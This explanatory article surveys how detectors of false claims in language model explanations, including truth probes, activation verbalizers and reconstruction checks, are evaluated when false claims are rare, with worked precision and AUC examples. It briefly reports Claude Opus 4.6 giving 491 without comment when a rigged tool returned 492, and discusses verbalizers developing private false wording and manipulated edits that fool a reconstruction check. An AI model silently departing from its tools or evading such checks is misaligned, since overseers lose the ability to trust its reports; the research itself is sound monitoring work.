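# Evaluating detectors of false claims in language model explanations when false claims are rare

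## What counts as a false claim in an explanation, and how rare are false claims?

Large language models are programs trained to continue text, and most chatbots and coding assistants now run on them. When asked a question, they usually give an explanation along with the answer. Researchers have also begun to train language models to describe what another model is computing internally. Both kinds of text can contain false statements, and readers often have no easy way to tell which ones are false. Researchers therefore build detectors, which give each statement a score that is higher when the statement is more likely to be false. Many detectors are probes, which are small classifiers that read a property directly from the numbers inside a model.

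Detectors are hard to test when false statements are rare. If one statement in a hundred is false, a detector that does very well on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements can still raise mostly false alarms in use. A sample of a few hundred statements may also contain too few false ones to measure the detector's performance reliably. It therefore helps to know how often false statements occur before choosing a metric, and that rate depends a good deal on what counts as false.

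### Two kinds of explanation

The familiar kind of explanation comes with an ordinary answer. For example, a user might ask which of two medicines is safer with alcohol, and the model picks one and gives reasons. These include facts about the medicines, a step of inference, and perhaps a remark about what decided the choice. A reader can check the facts in a medical textbook, but not the remark, because it is about the model itself.

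The other kind describes an activation, the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). A verbalizer is a language model trained to turn an activation into a text explanation. Most of the evidence on verbalizers concerns one design, the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed at the AI company Anthropic and describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The verbalizer reads an activation *h* and writes an explanation *z*, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to reconstruct *h* from *z* alone. The verbalizer's reward is −‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖², where *ĥ*(*z*) is the reconstruction, so the reward rises as the reconstruction gets closer to *h*. Both models are first trained on summaries written by another language model, which is why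 the explanations read like English. The reward has no term for truth, so a false phrase doesn't lower it if the reconstructor can ignore the phrase, and raises it if the phrase helps the reconstructor.

### From explanation to claims

A paragraph that gets the topic right and a name wrong is neither true nor false as a whole, so evaluators work with claims, each one a statement that someone can check on its own. Usually a judge, meaning a language model used to label claims, does the splitting too. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give a compact example. The source text is a line about a performer: Jonn Hart is a stage name, and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer's explanation of an activation from that line breaks up roughly like this:

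1. The last clause gives his full name as Kristopher Ellis.
2. It gives his last name as Scott Gellell.
3. It gives his full name as Tracy Ellzell.
4. A period or a continuation has to come next.

The three names are false. The remark about the period is a prediction about text that has not appeared yet, and Lek and colleagues don't count predictions or claims about hidden computation. The explanation therefore has three counted claims, all of them false.

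A different judge might also have extracted the vaguer claim that the line reveals a performer's real name, which is true, so three out of four claims would be false. A judge that combined the invented names into one claim about the man's identity would count one false claim out of two. The base rate, the share of claims in a set that are false, could therefore be 100%, 75% or 50% for the same explanation, depending on how the judge splits it into claims. This makes a base rate hard to compare with others unless the splitting rule is reported too.

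### False about what?

Suppose a model reads a passage that misprints the opening year of the Sydney Harbour Bridge as 1923 instead of 1932. A claim about that date can be wrong about at least four things.

One standard for judging a claim is whether it is true of the world. Suppose a passage misprints the year a bridge opened as 1923. If the model answers that the bridge opened in 1923, the claim is false, even though it matches the passage. Another standard is whether the claim is true of the source text. A verbalizer that writes "the passage dates the bridge to 1923" has made a true claim by this standard. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a benchmark of methods for catching false answers, distinguishes factual hallucination (the output conflicts with established facts) from faithfulness hallucination (the output departs from the material supplied). Checking a claim against the source text is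 easy because the passage is available, and most published error rates for verbalizers use that standard.

But the verbalizer receives only one vector, not the passage itself. That vector is taken at one token, possibly many words after the date, and may no longer contain the year. If it doesn't, a verbalizer that writes "1923" has guessed correctly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports this in artificial stories with known contents. When asked about details that had not yet appeared when the activation was taken, a verbalizer stated them anyway and was right in 102 of 800 claims, about the rate expected from guessing among eight options. Those 102 claims are true of the story, but the activation doesn't support them.

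A claim can also contradict the source text and still describe the activation correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without comment. The verbalizer's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool ran, and a separate technique that traces how internal features influence an output supported that account. A claim that the result is 491 contradicts the tool output in the transcript, but it is probably a correct description of the activation. Anyone who scored it against the source text alone would mark it as false, even though it is the kind of finding an auditor wants.

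Finally, a claim can be wrong about what the model's computation used. The year may be readable from the activation but have no influence on the next word. Dingeto makes this distinction explicitly. Training made certain content easy to read from a model's activations, but altering the activation barely changed the model's behaviour. Testing whether the model uses some content requires intervening on the activation and seeing what changes, because even a more careful reading can't show this.

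Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second line Opus 4.6 would end with "rabbit". They took the explanation at the line break and replaced every rabbit-related word with a mouse-related one. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation. With strong enough steering, the rabbit ending disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though they counted the steering as successful only about half the time. This is decent evidence that the theme of the explanation was related to what the model was about to write. It is weaker evidence for any single claim, because the edit changed all the rabbit words at once and the same explanations also referred to earlier lines of verse that did not exist.

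The other rates in this section come from checking claims against the world or the source text. Claims about what a model is thinking mostly have nothing to be checked against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results on false claims cover only claims about the input text, and that a model's belief that it is being tested, for example, cannot be observed directly. Auditors care most about claims of this kind, but the error rate for these claims is unknown and could be higher or lower than the rate for claims about the text.

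### Contradicted or merely unsupported

A claim checked against the source text can fail in two ways. Lek and colleagues label a claim supported if the source states or entails it, contradicted if the source is incompatible with it, and unsupported if neither applies. Their judge must quote the exact evidence before labeling a claim supported or contradicted. "His real name is Kristopher Ellis" is contradicted because the line gives another name. "He grew up in Oakland" would be unsupported because the line has no information about where he grew up.

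Whether an unsupported claim is false depends on what it is about. If a passage never mentions Oakland, the claim that the performer grew up there may well be true, but the claim that the passage mentions Oakland is false. Verbalizers make many claims of the second kind. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, the input was about Korean historical records, and the explanation referred to a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not include. The reference is a fairly reasonable guess about the subject matter, but it is wrong as a claim about the text.

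Lek and colleagues count contradicted and unsupported claims together in one figure, which they call assertion risk. This is defensible for text that is supposed to describe a source. It also makes their figures an upper limit on the rate of contradicted claims, so a detector tested only on catching contradicted claims would face a lower base rate on the same explanations. Before labelling, evaluators have to decide whether to count the two kinds together, because the decision changes which claims the detector is supposed to catch.

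### Measured rates

Lek and colleagues applied their judge to four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic's researchers had released for openly available models.

| Model whose activations the verbalizer describes | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of explanation tokens in those claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
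| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

Most claims from released verbalizers are therefore false, so these models are not a low-base-rate case. A detector that flagged every claim would be right 76 to 93% of the time, and a useful one would have to pick out the minority of claims that are true. A single automated judge produced the labels, so the exact figures may be off, but only an extraordinarily bad judge would label 76% of claims false if the true rate were 1%.

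Most of the specific details in these same explanations are wrong, but the explanations still contain a lot of information about the source text. When a language model saw only the explanation and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates, it chose correctly 97 to 99% of the time.

More training of the same kind does not seem to reduce false claims. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, working with Claude models, had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The two teams used different models and judges, which may fully explain the disagreement, and neither saw the rate fall. Lek and colleagues also tested a changed reward, under which the reconstructor has to use the explanation to guide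 it in removing noise from an activation. This lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims to between 61 and 73%, so they were still far from rare.

The rate varies a lot around this average, depending on the type of claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary prose and had a judge sort the claims by how specific they were. Some described a theme (the text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty), some named an entity, and some gave a detail such as a supposed quotation. The source text supported thematic claims more often than specific ones. Claims that also appeared in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers advise readers to look for themes and repeated claims, and to distrust specific details.

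Claims about themes are false less often than claims about names and quotations, partly because a vague claim has less to get wrong. Dingeto's measurements suggest another reason. On the Qwen verbalizer, simple classifiers recovered the gist of the input from the activation with about 18% accuracy after correction for chance, against about 6% for specific facts. If the specifics mostly aren't in the activation, a verbalizer that supplies them anyway will often be wrong. The base rate of false claims in a test set therefore depends on the mix of claims, and a set heavy in themes will have a lower rate than one heavy in names and quotations, even when both come from the same verbalizer.

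Ordinary answers vary even more. Cherif put 50 questions from each of three collections to four small models and counted false answers:

| Question set | False answers |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science, multiple choice) | 2.5% (5 of 200) |
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 74% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that people commonly get wrong) | 93% (186 of 200) |

The same models' false-answer rates varied by a factor of 37 across the three question sets, so a model's false-answer rate is meaningful only for a particular set of questions. These models are very small by current standards, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. A stronger model would presumably do better on all three sets, so the individual rates matter less than the difference between sets.

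Dingeto's artificial stories show the most extreme contrast in rates of false claims. For one model, specially trained to keep certain content readable in its activations, none of the verbalizer's 1,200 claims about details the activation could hold were false, while 706 of its 800 claims about details the activation could not hold were false. The pooled base rate is 35%, far from the rate in either group (0% and 88%).

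### Tokens, claims and answers

These studies also count different things, and the choice of unit alone can change the rate substantially. In Lek and colleagues' own retrained autoencoder for Gemma-3-12B, 78% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, but those claims made up 44% of the explanation's tokens.

The share of answers that contain a false claim is higher than the share of claims that are false. If an answer contains *k* claims and each is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the answer contains at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1% and 20 claims per answer, that is about 18%. Conversely, if 2.5% of such answers contained a false claim, the rate per claim would be only about 0.13%. In practice, errors tend to cluster, since an answer that describes the wrong person will get both the birthplace and the career wrong. The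 same number of false claims then affects fewer answers than it would if errors were independent. Because "2.5% of answers" and "1% of claims" describe different populations, a detector that checks claims one at a time needs the base rate per claim.

Low base rates are still realistic. They can arise when a capable model answers questions whose answers it mostly knows, as in the school science set, or when a verbalizer reports only content that stays readable in its target model. They can also result from a narrow definition, as when an evaluator looks only for contradicted claims about dosage and counts all other claims as acceptable.

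### Ten thousand claims

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 claims are false. We assume that every label is correct, although real judges can mislabel claims. A detector gives each claim a score and flags the claim as false if the score is above a threshold that the operator picks. At the chosen threshold, the detector flags 90 of the false claims and 495 of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
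|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True claims | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The basic measures are all ratios of entries in this table:

- The base rate is the share of claims that are false: 100 / 10,000 = 1%.
- Recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of true claims that the detector flags: 495 / 9,900 = 5%.
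- Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false: 90 / 585 ≈ 15.4%.

The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. Both start from the number of true claims flagged by mistake, but dividing by all true claims gives a false-positive rate of 5%, while dividing by all flags shows that almost 85% of them are wrong.

The base rate is a property of the set of claims, so no detector setting can change it. The other three measures depend on the detector's threshold. Raising the threshold removes some of the 495 false alarms, but usually also means missing some of the 90 false claims the detector had caught. Lowering it may catch the 10 false claims the detector missed, but also flags more true ones.

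Plain accuracy, the share of all claims the detector classifies correctly, is nearly useless here. This detector classifies 9,495 of 10,000 claims correctly, or about 95%. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time but would find no false claims. A person who checks the 585 claims that this detector flags will find 90 false ones, and will have to rule out five or six true claims for each.

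## How does a probe detect a false claim?

In the ten-thousand-claim example, the detector gave every claim a score. Scores can come from looking up each claim, but a single sentence can contain many claims, and each may need several searches. A probe takes much less work because it uses activations the model already computes.

Researchers use probes to find false claims in two ways. A truth probe learns from labelled examples how activations differ between false claims and true ones. A discrepancy detector uses probes to read particular content from an activation, such as a place name, and flags a claim if the explanation names a different place.

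### Training a truth probe

Training starts with claims that a person or a judge has labelled true or false. The researcher runs a model on the text that contains each claim and saves the activations at the claim's tokens. Models process text through a stack of layers, so the researcher also has to pick a layer to read. Each saved activation is a vector *h* of *d* numbers (*d* is 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model). Logistic regression converts the vector into a number between 0 and 1:

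*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, *h* = (2, −1), and the probe had *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, the sum inside the brackets would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. The token's score would be σ(1.5), or about 0.82. The opposite activation, (−2, 1), would score about 0.03.

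Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* so that false claims get high scores and true claims get low ones. With *y* = 1 for a false claim and *y* = 0 for a true one, the fitting procedure minimises

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖²

The sum runs over the training examples and penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The last term discourages large weights, and *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of this kind. Some constraint on the weights is needed because the training sets are often small. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026), for example, fits up to 4,096 weights on about 280 training examples. With more weights than examples, a probe can usually fit its training labels perfectly even if those labels are random, so only its performance on held-out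 claims shows whether it works.

Researchers often change the mix of true and false examples too. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) trains linear probes to spot invented parts of citations, such as authors and titles. It discards examples from the larger class until the two classes are equal in size, in both the training and test data. This stops a probe from scoring well by always choosing the more common class, but it also means that the probe's outputs suit a population in which half the examples are false, rather than one in a hundred.

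### From token scores to a claim score

A claim usually covers several tokens, so the researcher needs a rule for turning many activations into one score. Suppose a false claim contains the words "born in 2002", which the model splits into four tokens, and a probe gives them these invented scores:

| Token | born | in | 20 | 02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The maximum token score is 0.90 and the mean is 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the claim if it uses the maximum and misses it if it uses the mean. The maximum works well for errors confined to one or two tokens, but it gives long claims more chances to reach a high score, so long true claims will tend to cause more false alarms than short ones.

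*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) averages the activations over each citation's tokens, then applies the probe once to the average. For a linear probe, this amounts to averaging the values of *w* · *h* + *b* before applying σ. Aiersilan, like O'Neill and colleagues, instead uses only the activation at the last token, where the model has processed the whole statement.

A probe can also read an activation before the model has written anything. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) compares reading at this point with reading near the end of the finished answer. The earlier probe can predict that an answer will probably be wrong, but it can't pick out a false claim because no claims exist yet.

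### A truth probe on long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested truth probes on answers that run to several paragraphs. They used entities (such as names, dates and citations) as their unit rather than claims, because an entity occupies definite tokens in the answer. A judge that splits an answer into claims usually rewords them, which makes it hard to tell which tokens belong to which claim.

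The researchers started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that call for factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, including questions about legal cases and requests for citations. They told open models to answer the questions with as many specific details as possible, which produces many false entities. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to web search, then picked out the entities, searched for evidence and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as false.

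The probe is the logistic regression above, reading a layer 95% of the way through the model. The training loss is more elaborate, because a label covers a whole entity even if only part of it is wrong:

loss = (1 − ω) Σ_tokens *w_i* · CE(*y_i*, *p_i*) + ω Σ_entities CE(*y_s*, max *p_i*)

CE is the same penalty for mistakes as before, and *w_i* is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, so that the many ordinary tokens don't outweigh the entity tokens. The first sum treats every token of a false entity as false. The second is small when at least one token in each false entity scores high and every token in each true entity scores low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe begins by learning from every token and ends by concentrating on the highest-scoring token in each entity. An entity's final score is the highest score among its tokens.

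The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false entity scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Recall is the share of false entities flagged at a threshold that also flags 10% of true entities. Semantic entropy, which doesn't use a probe, samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings vary.

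| Test set | Method | AUC | Recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| | Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| | Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 26% |
| | Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| | Probe with adapters | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 55% |
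| | Linear probe | 0.95 | 86% |
| | Probe with adapters | 0.98 | 95% |

The adapters are small trainable additions to the model's layers. They improve detection, but unlike a plain linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, they also alter what it writes. The training loss therefore needed an extra term to keep the outputs close to the original model's.

The linear probe clearly beats semantic entropy here and doesn't require the model to generate extra answers. But on long text it misses about a third of the false entities while wrongly flagging one true entity in ten. Obeso and colleagues consider even their best probes too unreliable for production use.

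Some of a probe's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, their labelling pipeline caught 729 of them (81%) and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as false, which is higher than the 10% false-positive rate at which they report recall. A person who checked 50 entities from real answers agreed with the pipeline on 84% of them. Even a perfect probe would therefore look imperfect when scored against these labels. But a probe that had learned to copy the pipeline's mistakes could score too well, so a probe's true performance could be higher or lower than reported.

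Focusing on entities also leaves out a common kind of false claim, in which the entities are real but the relation between them is wrong, as in "Marie Curie was born in Paris." The labelling pipeline sometimes marked a longer phrase in such cases, but Obeso and colleagues didn't design the probe for them. Using the highest entity score in a claim as the claim's score will probably miss many of these errors.

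### Near-perfect scores on easier tests

Aiersilan's results look much better. Linear probes on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, 0.92 to 0.96 on a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, and nearly 1 on two other sets. The probes worked best mostly on the middle layers of Llama and Mistral and on somewhat later layers of Qwen.

The test was easier than Obeso and colleagues' because the models only read answers supplied by each benchmark, one true and one false, so no probe had to catch a mistake that its own model had just made. In one of the sets where probes scored almost perfectly, language models had written the false answers, so a probe could do well partly by recognising how such answers are worded. Aiersilan also reports the best layer out of 29 or more, apparently chosen by the same scores, and each test split had only about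 80 items. That would raise the figures a little, though not from 0.87 to 0.998. The experiment is good evidence that activations can separate these true and false statements, but weaker evidence about how well a probe would check a model's own explanations.

The two studies described so far used linear probes, but a small neural network might find patterns that a weighted sum can't. Aiersilan tried one and gained at most 0.01 in AUC on any combination of model and dataset. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report a larger gain. On long answers with entity labels of the kind Obeso and colleagues made, their neural network reached an AUC of 0.95, against 0.90 for a linear probe. But recall at a 10% false-positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%, so most of the gain came at thresholds that flag a larger share of true entities. Their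 reported accuracies also match the AUCs to four decimal places, which is almost certainly a mistake, so this is weak evidence for replacing linear probes.

Truth probes can also check claims against a source text. O'Neill and colleagues feed a document and a sentence about it to a separate model, which didn't write either, and read that model's activation at the final full stop. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, reached 0.99 on news summaries with fabricated details. On short stories whose last sentence contradicts something earlier (a bald character goes for a haircut, for example), it reached 0.84 with the best model. The score may be lower because invented details are easier to detect than contradictions that depend on an inference.

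### Comparing the text with the activation

A detector can check a verbalizer's explanation more directly. If the explanation says that a story takes place in a market, a probe can read the place from the same activation that the verbalizer explained, and the detector can compare the two. Dingeto built a discrepancy detector this way for the artificial stories described earlier.

Each story fills five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The name, place and object appear before the point where Dingeto takes the activation, and the other two appear only afterwards. The model that reads the stories is tiny, with eight layers and activations of 256 numbers. For each slot, Dingeto trains a separate probe that gives a probability to every possible word. If the slot has *V* possible words, the probability of word *v* is

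*p*(*v*) = exp(*w_v* · *h* + *b_v*) / Σ_u exp(*w_u* · *h* + *b_u*)

where the sum runs over all *V* words. This is logistic regression extended to more than two options. The detector takes the most probable word and compares it with the word in the explanation. If they differ and the probability is above 0.9, it flags the claim. If the probability is 0.9 or lower, it gives no verdict.

One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, but the verbalizer for a standard model described Mia at a market, carrying a mirror. If the place probe gave "forest" a probability of 0.95, the detector would flag "market". If it gave "forest" only 0.6, the detector would give no verdict and miss the false claim. Unlike a truth probe, this detector needs no examples of false claims for training, because its probes are trained on the stories and their known contents.

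On the standard model, the verbalizer made 1,200 claims about names, places and objects, and 733 were false. The detector flagged 27 claims, all of them false. Precision was therefore 100%, although 27 flags are too few to establish that it would stay that high. Recall was 3.7%, mostly because under the 0.9 rule the probes' confidence was too low for a verdict on 63% of these claims. The activation retained little information about the places and objects by the time Dingeto read it.

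Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model by attaching small linear classifiers to a layer during training and adding their errors to the model's usual loss. This trains the model to keep chosen content readable at that layer. New probes, trained separately, then check the claims. RECAP produced the specially trained model mentioned earlier, whose verbalizer made no false claims about names, places or objects. The probes gave high confidence to every such claim, and the detector correctly flagged none of them. This is useful evidence about false alarms, but the test couldn't measure recall because there were no false claims to find.

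### The same idea on a real language model

Dingeto also applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text. Here the chosen content was a list of 64 words, and each claim was that one of them occurred in the last 64 tokens. A program could check each claim exactly by searching the text. A probe estimated whether each word was present, and a low estimate for a word in the explanation counted as evidence that the claim was false.

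The AUC was 0.965 for the model trained with RECAP and 0.823 for a control model trained without it. At the chosen threshold, the RECAP monitor caught 93% of false claims, and 87% of its flags were correct.

These figures don't include the false-positive rate, but we can estimate it. In Dingeto's main audit of the RECAP model, the verbalizer made 252 claims about words, of which about 112 (44.4%) were true and 140 were false. If the monitor's results come from the same claims, it caught about 130 of the false ones. A precision of 87% then implies about 150 flags, about 20 of them on true claims, which gives a false-positive rate of roughly 17%. The precision is high partly because 56% of the claims were false, so a detector that flagged every claim would have had a precision of 56%.

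This single-author preprint covers small models, and most of its experiments used only one random seed. Every claim comes from a fixed template and a closed vocabulary, whereas an auditor reading "the model suspects that the user is a minor" has no list of 64 words to check it against. The benefit also did not extend to words outside the list. For the next 64 words, which RECAP had not covered, a monitor on the RECAP model reached an AUC of 0.66 against randomly chosen false words, compared with 0.70 for the control. The experiments support the fairly narrow conclusion that a probe can check claims about content that someone has chosen in advance and trained the model to keep readable.

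### What the 1.5% base rate refers to

Dingeto attributes the switch from verdicts to AUC on Pythia-160M to a "1.5% base rate", but doesn't say what it is a rate of. About 56% of the RECAP verbalizer's claims about words were false, as were about 94% of the control's, so the 1.5% cannot be the share of the verbalizer's claims that were false, and the monitor did not reach its 87% precision with false claims that rare.

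The figure does fit the rate at which a given word is present. Dingeto tested 400 positions in the text against a list of 64 words, which makes 25,600 combinations of a position and a word. The paper reports that the word was present in 381 of these, or 1.49%.

The recall figures support this reading. If about 112 claims were true and 381 words were present, the verbalizer would have named 29% of the present words, which matches the paper's reported recall of 0.29. Dingeto also uses "base rate" elsewhere for how often a word occurs in a window of text. The paper never defines the 1.5%, but it is very probably the rate of present words.

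This would also explain why the 0.9 rule from the stories doesn't carry over. A probe that had learned only how rare the words are would give each one a 1.5% chance of being present. It would then be 98.5% confident that any word in the explanation was absent, so the rule would flag every claim.

### Reconstruction error as a verifier

Natural language autoencoders already come with something that could serve as a check, the reconstructor. A researcher can delete one claim from an explanation and see how much worse the reconstruction gets. If *z*₋c is the explanation *z* without claim *c*, the effect of the claim is

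Δ(*c*) = ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*₋c)‖² − ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

A claim that describes something in the activation should have a large Δ, and an invented one should have a Δ near zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Opus 4.6. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text's subject hurt more than deleting unrelated false claims. But the differences were noisy within individual explanations, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

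A single name or date may make very little difference to the whole vector. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen verbalizer with a false alternative. Reconstruction quality, on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect is 1, fell by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the claims. The test is insensitive, so it probably undercounts the claims that matter, but a score that barely changes for most claims can't separate true claims from false ones.

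The editing can distort the result. When Dingeto used language models to make the replacements, one model often also rewrote neighbouring text, which made claims look about seven times as important to reconstruction as they were. A second model changed only the intended claim in 99% of cases.

A worse problem arises in the artificial stories, where the verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together and can develop false wording that works for both. In the story about Mia, replacing the false word "market" lowered the reconstruction score by 0.10, and replacing the false word "mirror" lowered it by 0.11. Replacing "Mia", which was true, lowered it by only 0.01, so trusting the claims that mattered most to reconstruction would have meant trusting false ones. A reconstructor trained separately depended much less on this false wording.

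It isn't clear how much this happens in larger systems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the Claude explanations or translating them into French only slightly worsened reconstruction, which suggests that those models weren't relying on a private code.

Dingeto also compared probes with the reconstruction score under deliberate manipulation on Pythia-160M. He changed a true word in an explanation to a false one, choosing the false word that kept the reconstruction score as high as possible. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the chosen one lowered it by only 0.022. A probe on the RECAP model still separated true words from these false ones with an AUC of 0.95, while on the control model the AUC fell to 0.51. A probe has an advantage over the reconstruction score because changing the text can't change the activation, but it works only if the relevant content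 can be read from the activation.

### What a probe cannot show

A truth probe may work by detecting something other than truth. If false claims in the training data mostly concern obscure people, a probe can do well by detecting obscurity, and it will then flag true claims about obscure people. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tests for a related shortcut, question difficulty. The study predicted each question's estimated difficulty from the same activations its probe used, then tried to separate 2,363 fabricated citations from 2,224 real ones using only that prediction. The result was 0.522, where 0.5 is chance, so difficulty, at least as estimated here, doesn't explain what the probe detects. Other suspected shortcuts need their own checks.

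A low score doesn't mean that the model's claim is true. If a model has learned a popular misconception from its training data, it may process the false claim in much the same way as a true one, and the activation would then contain little for a probe to detect.

A discrepancy detector has a different limitation because its probes are linear. They may miss content that the activation encodes in a more complicated form, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a verbalizer might be able to read that content. A probe's failure to find the forest is therefore weak evidence that the activation doesn't encode one.

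As described earlier, a probe can correctly read content that the model does not use. A detector could therefore confirm the claim "the text mentions a forest" without supporting the claim "the model chose its answer because of the forest".

O'Neill and colleagues took the direction given by their truth probe's weights and added it to or removed it from a model's activations as the model wrote. This changed the rate of unsupported statements, so the direction had some influence on the model's output. The result is evidence about the direction's average effect over many outputs, but it doesn't establish why the model gave any particular answer.

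## Why can a detector with a high AUC raise mostly false alarms?

Most of the probe studies described above report AUC, with many values between 0.85 and 1. AUC measures how well a detector ranks false claims above true ones. Someone checking the flagged claims also needs to know the detector's precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how rare false claims are.

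### Precision and the base rate

Bayes' rule gives precision from three numbers: the base rate π, the recall *R* and the false-positive rate *F*. A randomly chosen claim is false and flagged with probability π*R*. It is true and flagged with probability (1 − π)*F*. Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives precision:

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

The detector in the ten-thousand-claim example had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If both stay fixed while the base rate changes, the results for 10,000 claims are:

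| Base rate | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 66.7% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | about 500 of 9,990 | 1.8% |

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged claim is false are the odds before flagging, π/(1 − π), multiplied by *R*/*F*. For this detector *R*/*F* is 18, so at a base rate of 1% a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99. For half of the flagged claims to be false, *R*/*F* would have to be 99, which at 90% recall requires a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%.

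When false claims are rare, lowering the false-positive rate increases precision much more than raising recall does. At a base rate of 1%, catching all 100 false claims instead of 90 would raise precision only from 15.4% to 16.8%. Halving the false-positive rate while still catching 90 would raise it from 15.4% to 26.7%.

Researchers can rarely check this formula on real data, because they seldom know the truth about everything a detector flags. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) describes a case in finance where this check was possible. The detector used sudden moves in stock-index futures prices to identify economic announcements, and an official calendar showed which candidates were real announcements. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, every candidate was real, so precision was 100%. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of candidates were real and precision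 was 91%. On business days 6 to 16, only 10.5% were real, and precision fell to 18% (109 of 596 detections).

Someone who averaged the precision from the Federal Reserve dates and the first Fridays would have expected 95.5% precision on the remaining days. The formula predicted 17.7%, but it used the recall from the remaining days, about 66%, which nobody would know in advance. With the 90% recall from the Federal Reserve dates, the formula would have predicted about 23%, still far closer to the actual precision than 95.5%.

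The Federal Reserve dates contained nothing the detector could flag by mistake, so testing on them could not measure its false-positive rate. Released verbalizers pose a milder version of this problem. Because most of their claims are false, almost any detector will look precise on them.

### What AUC measures

AUC is the probability that a random false claim scores higher than a random true one, with ties counted as half. Suppose a detector gives three false claims scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four true claims scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The false claim scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of a false and a true claim, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two false claims and one true claim, so its precision is 67%.

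Replacing each true claim with 100 copies gives 1,200 pairs. The false claim scores higher in 1,000 of them, so the AUC is still 0.83. But the same threshold now flags two false claims and 100 true ones, so precision is 2%. Adding more true claims with the same spread of scores creates more pairs but doesn't change the share that the detector ranks correctly.

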